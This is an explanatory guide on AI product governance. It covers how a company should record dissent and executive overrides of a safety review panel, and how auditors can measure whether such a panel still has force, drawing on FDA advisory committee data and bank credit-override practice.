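The clinic company should name dissenting panel members, at least internally. Members are responsible for their votes, and directors who read an override record need to know whether the lone dissenter was the panel's only doctor. The company should not keep a transcript of the discussion. The Federal Reserve's members became more cautious when their transcripts were to be published, even with a five-year delay, so a promise to delay publication probably wouldn't make the panel speak freely. A short statement written by the dissenter after the debate preserves the argument and still lets people think aloud during the discussion.

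The statement should include a prediction. The fifth panel member might write that she expects the assistant to miss about 24 of every 800 urgent messages and to get the rest to a nurse within an hour. She could add that she would change her vote if nurses stopped checking the messages the assistant had not flagged. Six months later, the company could compare her prediction with what happened and learn about both her judgement and the product.

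The company could publish the vote and both sides' arguments with the release, and the members' names a year later. The delay gives members some protection from a campaign against them while the decision is still controversial, though colleagues will often guess who wrote what. If a member has received threats, or if naming her would identify a patient or reveal a security flaw, the company should publish only the argument.

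Staff should choose whether the record names them. A named objection is easier to follow up, because the panel can question the person who made it. For example, it can ask an engineer which messages an AI assistant missed and how the test worked. If the objection is anonymous, the secretary can pass questions back through the reporting channel, but this is slower. In a team of three, technical details in an anonymous objection identify its author anyway. The secretary should then remove those details, check the new version with the author, and record only the argument. Some evidence will be lost, and the panel may have to order a new test to replace it.

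Outside reviewers should always sign their findings, since their reputation is the main reason to believe them. The company can reasonably ask them to wait up to 90 days before describing a security flaw, so that it has time to fix the flaw. It has no comparable reason to delay a reviewer's statement that they disagree with the company's risk assessment, or that the company has removed evidence. If a reviewer thinks a release is too dangerous, that statement should reach the panel and the directors before the release, even if the technical details stay secret for longer.

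## How to tell from the records whether a board still has force

A board that has lost its force can have fewer objections on file than one that still has it, because people stop writing them down when nobody acts on them. An auditor, new director or regulator should therefore check the board's own count of refusals and overrides against what the company released and what happened afterwards.

### Seven measures

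| Measure | Calculation | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | Cases the panel reviewed, divided by all cases the rules required it to review | A list of releases from the release system, not from the panel |
| Refusal rate | Refusals at the first decision, divided by all first decisions | Dated decisions, including delays, with each resubmission linked to the original |
| Change rate | Proposals the team changed because of the review, divided by all proposals reviewed | The version submitted and the version released |
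| Override rate | Refusals that someone overrode, divided by all refusals | Every refusal and every override order |
| Complete-record rate | Overrides whose record contains every required item, divided by all overrides | The override records, and a list of products released after a refusal |
| Time to override | Working days from the refusal to the signed order | The date and time of both |
| Harm comparison | Share of overridden refusals that led to serious harm, beside the same share for approvals | Incident reports that use one definition and one follow-up period for both groups |

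A company can make its override rate look lower by dividing overrides by all reviews instead of by refusals. If the clinic panel reviews 50 releases and refuses ten, and the chief executive overrides nine of those refusals, the override rate is 90 per cent. Dividing by all 50 reviews would give 18 per cent.

The auditor should count first decisions and resubmissions separately, because teams that fail once often pass on the second attempt, as they do at the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The auditor should also look for softer forms of refusal. The OpenAI committee, for example, made many requests for more data, which would be missed by counting only its two formal delays.

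### An example with small numbers

Suppose an auditor collects these invented figures for the clinic panel's first three years.

| | First 18 months | Next 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that required review | 60 | 60 |
| Cases reviewed | 50 (83%) | 40 (67%) |
| Refusals at the first decision | 10 (20%) | 0 |
| Proposals changed because of the review | 30 (60%) | 8 (20%) |
| Refusals overridden | 9 of 10 | – |
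| Complete override records | 6 of 9 | – |
| Median time to override | 3 working days | – |
| Serious incidents after overridden refusals | 2 of 9 | – |
| Serious incidents after approvals | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The second period has no refusals, no overrides and no incomplete records, which would look good in an annual report. Its 40 reviews are too few to show that the panel almost never refuses. If the panel refuses each proposal with probability *r*, the chance of no refusals in 40 reviews is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 7.2 per cent, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on the refusal rate. Dividing three by the number of reviews gives nearly the same answer. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 reviews without a refusal, which would take ten years for a panel that hears 30 cases a year.

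The nine overrides out of ten give a 95 per cent interval for the override rate of roughly 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, nine or more overrides in ten would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 9, 2) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 10, 1) gives the upper one. The auditor can fairly conclude that this chief executive overrides more often than not, but not that he overrides almost everything.

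Even a few refusals can be enough to detect a change. All ten of the panel's refusals came in the first 50 of its 90 reviews. If the panel had been equally likely to refuse throughout, that would happen only about once in 560 times, so something probably changed between the first 50 reviews and the last 40.

The harm figures are weaker evidence. Serious incidents followed two of the nine overridden refusals (22 per cent) and four of the 80 approvals (5 per cent), which suggests that the panel was refusing the right products. But if the six incidents had been distributed at random across the 89 releases, there would still have been about a one in nine chance of two or more following overrides. The auditor should report the difference and continue to record incidents.

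These calculations assume that the cases are independent and that nothing else changes within a period. If all nine overrides concerned the same product, the auditor has learned about only one dispute. The uncertainty is only about what the chief executive tends to do. He certainly overrode nine refusals, and the three incomplete records need an explanation regardless of the interval.

### Why the refusals stopped

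The teams may have learned what the panel wants. If so, early drafts and test reports should show problems that the teams fixed before submitting their proposals. The fall in the change rate fits this explanation, since better proposals need fewer changes.

Fear could equally explain why a panel rarely upholds objections. If engineers have stopped objecting because they are afraid, their test reports and messages will contain worries that never reached the panel's file. If an interested party has captured the panel, the file will contain the objections, but the panel will have dismissed them for weak reasons, perhaps after a change of members.

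The referral rate is evidence against the favorable explanation. Teams that expect easy approval have little reason to avoid the panel, yet the number of cases that went unreviewed doubled from 10 to 20. Some teams may only have wanted to save time, so the auditor still has to look at the 20 cases.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose reviewers refuse ten releases a year, and the chief executive overrides the five refusals with the weakest arguments. If the reviewers learn to keep those five objections to themselves, the override rate falls from 50 per cent to zero, although the chief executive hasn't changed his behaviour.

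### How often the FDA rejects its advisers' votes

The FDA provides the best public figures on how often an organisation rejects its reviewers' advice. Committees of outside experts vote on some new drugs and safety questions, and the agency may disregard the result. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined votes from 2008 to 2015. The agency went against the committee in 22 per cent of the 376 meetings, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers. The figure to compare with a company's overrides is the share of meetings in which the agency was more permissive, which was only about one in 18.

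Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 2010 to 2021 and found less disagreement, in 36 of 298 votes, or 12 per cent. The same study gives very different answers to narrower questions:

| What the study counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| FDA action against the vote, all types of decision | 36 of 298 | 12% |
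| New drugs approved within a year of a negative vote | 8 of 66 | 12% |
| New drugs approved by November 2022 after a negative vote | 20 of 60 | 33% |

The last row leaves out drugs that won a later committee vote, but it would still be unfair to call all 20 approvals overrides. Among drugs approved after a negative vote, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days, and new evidence may have emerged by then. The FDA rarely asked the committee to look again, however, so the advisers usually had no say on that evidence. A company's auditor should set the follow-up period in advance and list separately any release that went ahead on new evidence the panel never saw.

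Tied votes also need a counting rule. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts a tie as disagreement, while Daval and colleagues leave ties out. Counting their five ties as disagreements would raise the overall rate from 12 to about 14 per cent.

The rate of agreement stayed fairly steady while the committees' role shrank, so anyone who followed only that rate would have missed the larger change. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. They cite earlier research that found that the share of new drugs referred to a committee before approval fell even more steeply, from more than half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021.

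In 2025 the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases (43 per cent), compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three were approvals after negative votes. With only seven cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2025 rate is about 10 to 82 per cent, and an agency whose true rate was still 16 per cent would go against its advisers at least three times in seven about one year in 11. The fall in meetings is harder to attribute to chance. The National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026) reports 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before. The agency then went nine months without one, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month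 adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

An organisation can also get agreement by choosing who advises it. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* describes how the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, filled an expert panel on hormone replacement therapy with people who agreed with him about a safety warning he wanted removed. Diana Zuckerman, a critic who attended, complained that the public could not review the materials beforehand.

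MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, searched the published files of all 174 new drugs the agency approved from 2011 to 2015 for disagreements among its staff. They found recorded disagreement in 42 files (24 per cent), but only 12 concerned whether to approve the drug at all. The true figures may be higher, because staff may not have recorded every disagreement. The FDA has since moved towards publishing a single integrated review instead of one from each discipline, and the researchers question whether disagreements will still appear. A company's recorded dissents could likewise fall just because it redesigned a form.

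### How banks track overrides

Banks have far more data on overrides than any AI company. Many use a statistical model to score credit applicants, and normally refuse those who score below a cut-off. Approving someone below the cut-off is a *low-side override*, which resembles releasing a product that a panel has refused. Turning down someone above it is a *high-side override*.

The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, divides low-side overrides by the number of applicants below the cut-off rather than all applicants. (The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises many banks.) The manual tells examiners to worry if exceptions to lending policy are numerous or rising, but also if there are almost none, because the policy may be too vague to break. It also warns that dropping or changing the code that marks a loan as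 an exception can make exceptions harder to track.

Banks generally limit both kinds of override, according to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the regulator of national banks. They typically track how overrides perform by reason, sales channel, score band and approving analyst. An AI company could record the same details for each override, replacing the score with the panel's vote or the distance from the company's safety standard.

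The handbook also recommends comparing low-side overrides with the applicants who only just passed. The clinic company would compare overridden refusals with releases that the panel approved three to two. The example above compares overridden refusals with all approvals, which include many easy cases, so the overrides may look worse than they are.

It is less clear how many overrides are too many. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a high volume is equivalent to having no cut-off at all, though a temporary rise may be reasonable while staff learn to trust a new system. The trade site BankersOnline mentions a 10 per cent guideline that examiners reportedly used, but it was unwritten and the site advises against relying on it. AI companies should not adopt it as a safe level.

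A high override rate may also mean that the model is wrong. In 2011, US regulators told banks to track how overrides turned out, in guidance that the FDIC (2024) later posted in its own version. If overrides were common or consistently improved results, the model probably needed revision. By the same reasoning, if the clinic company's overridden releases do no more harm than its narrow approvals over several years, the panel's standard may be too strict. The regulators also suggested judging reviewers' influence by how often the bank had changed a model after they examined it, which is close to the change rate above.

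In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides. The new guidance still calls for experts with enough standing to bring about changes to challenge models, and it mentions keeping track of recommendations, responses and exceptions. But regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, though the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The older manuals are therefore useful as descriptions of good practice, but not as evidence of what regulators now demand.

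A more basic difference between a bank and a review board is that overriding a reviewer may discourage the next objection, whereas overriding a credit score doesn't change the next applicant's score. A strict limit on overrides could even discourage reviewers more, since an executive who has reached it may instead press the panel to withdraw its refusal.

### Checks that do not rely on the board's log

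The first check is to match releases to approvals. The auditor takes the list of products from the release system, compares it with app-store histories, customer contracts and support tickets, and looks for a signed approval, waiver or override for each product. A product with none of these is a possible bypass. The auditor should also sample the changes that teams labelled routine. If there are 2,000 of them and a random sample of 60 contains no wrong labels, nearly 100 of the 2,000 could still be wrong. Teams can evade this check by splitting a large change into small updates, or by getting approval for a feature while it is switched off and turning it on later, so the auditor should also compare what users could do at the start and end of the year.

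People who objected in the past can say what is missing from the records. The auditor should find them through test reports and old messages, not from a list the company supplies, and include people who have left. It helps to ask whether they ever kept a concern to themselves. Managers can undermine the interviews by sitting in on them or by reminding former staff of their confidentiality agreements, so the company should first give interviewees written permission to speak. Some former employees will have grievances, and everyone's memory is unreliable, so dated documents should support any serious claim.

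Blind re-review tests the panel's judgement. The auditor picks old cases at random, removes the vote, the outcome and any later news, and asks outside experts to decide them again. Suppose the experts see 12 of the clinic company's files from each period. They refuse three from the first period and four from the second, while the panel had refused two and none. The experts are about as strict as the panel used to be. Even if the panel's true refusal rate in the second period were 7 per cent, experts applying the same standard would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of refusing four or more of the 12 files. The most likely explanation is that the panel has become more lenient, not that the proposals have improved.

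This check takes the most work. If two experts each spend a day on every file, 24 cases take 48 working days in total. A company can manipulate the result by choosing lenient experts or tidying the files beforehand, so the auditor should choose the experts and use copies that the release system stored on the day of each decision. But if the original team left out a failed test, the experts will be misled just as the panel was.

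The last check is to review every override after a fixed time, such as six months, or when it expires, if that is sooner. The reviewer compares what happened with what the override's owner predicted. In the sample record for the clinic assistant, the chief executive expected 22 missed urgent messages in 30 days and thought 40 possible. If nurses counted 55, he misjudged the risk, even if no patient was harmed. A company can make the result look better by searching less carefully for misses, or avoid the review by replacing version 2.3 with version 2.4 and declaring the review unnecessary. The reviewer should therefore be someone other than the override's owner, follow the product through later versions, and record a missing count as a failed condition.

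### A checklist for the auditor

| What to check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Some have no approval, waiver or override | A clerical error that the team can document |
| Referrals | A falling share of eligible cases reaches the panel | A reviewed rule change now exempts minor updates |
| Refusals | They stop suddenly, or there are none in several years | Teams fix problems before they submit |
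| Changes after review | Teams change only the wording | Most proposals repeat an approved design |
| Overrides | The chief executive overrides most refusals | The panel's standard is out of date |
| Reversals | The panel withdraws refusals without new evidence | It found an error in its own reasoning |
| Override records | The owner, expiry date or panel's statement is missing, or someone wrote the record after the release | A documented emergency |
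| Time to override | Orders follow within hours of the refusal | Both sides had argued the case for weeks |
| Harm | It is more common after overrides than after narrow approvals, or nobody counts it | Chance, if there are few cases |
| Dissent | Split votes disappear, or objections in test reports never reach the panel | The team answered the objections earlier |
| Membership | Frequent objectors leave or lose their seats | Their fixed terms ended |
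| Definitions | A new meaning of "release" or "harm" comes just before a rate improves | A new law required the change |
| Expired overrides | The product is still in use | The panel has since approved it |

An auditor with only two days should match releases to approvals first. Even one product that reached patients without review is a definite finding, which the company can't attribute to a small sample. If every release has an approval but refusals have stopped, the auditor should then interview a few objectors, whose answers will help show whether a blind re-review is worth 48 days of experts' time.
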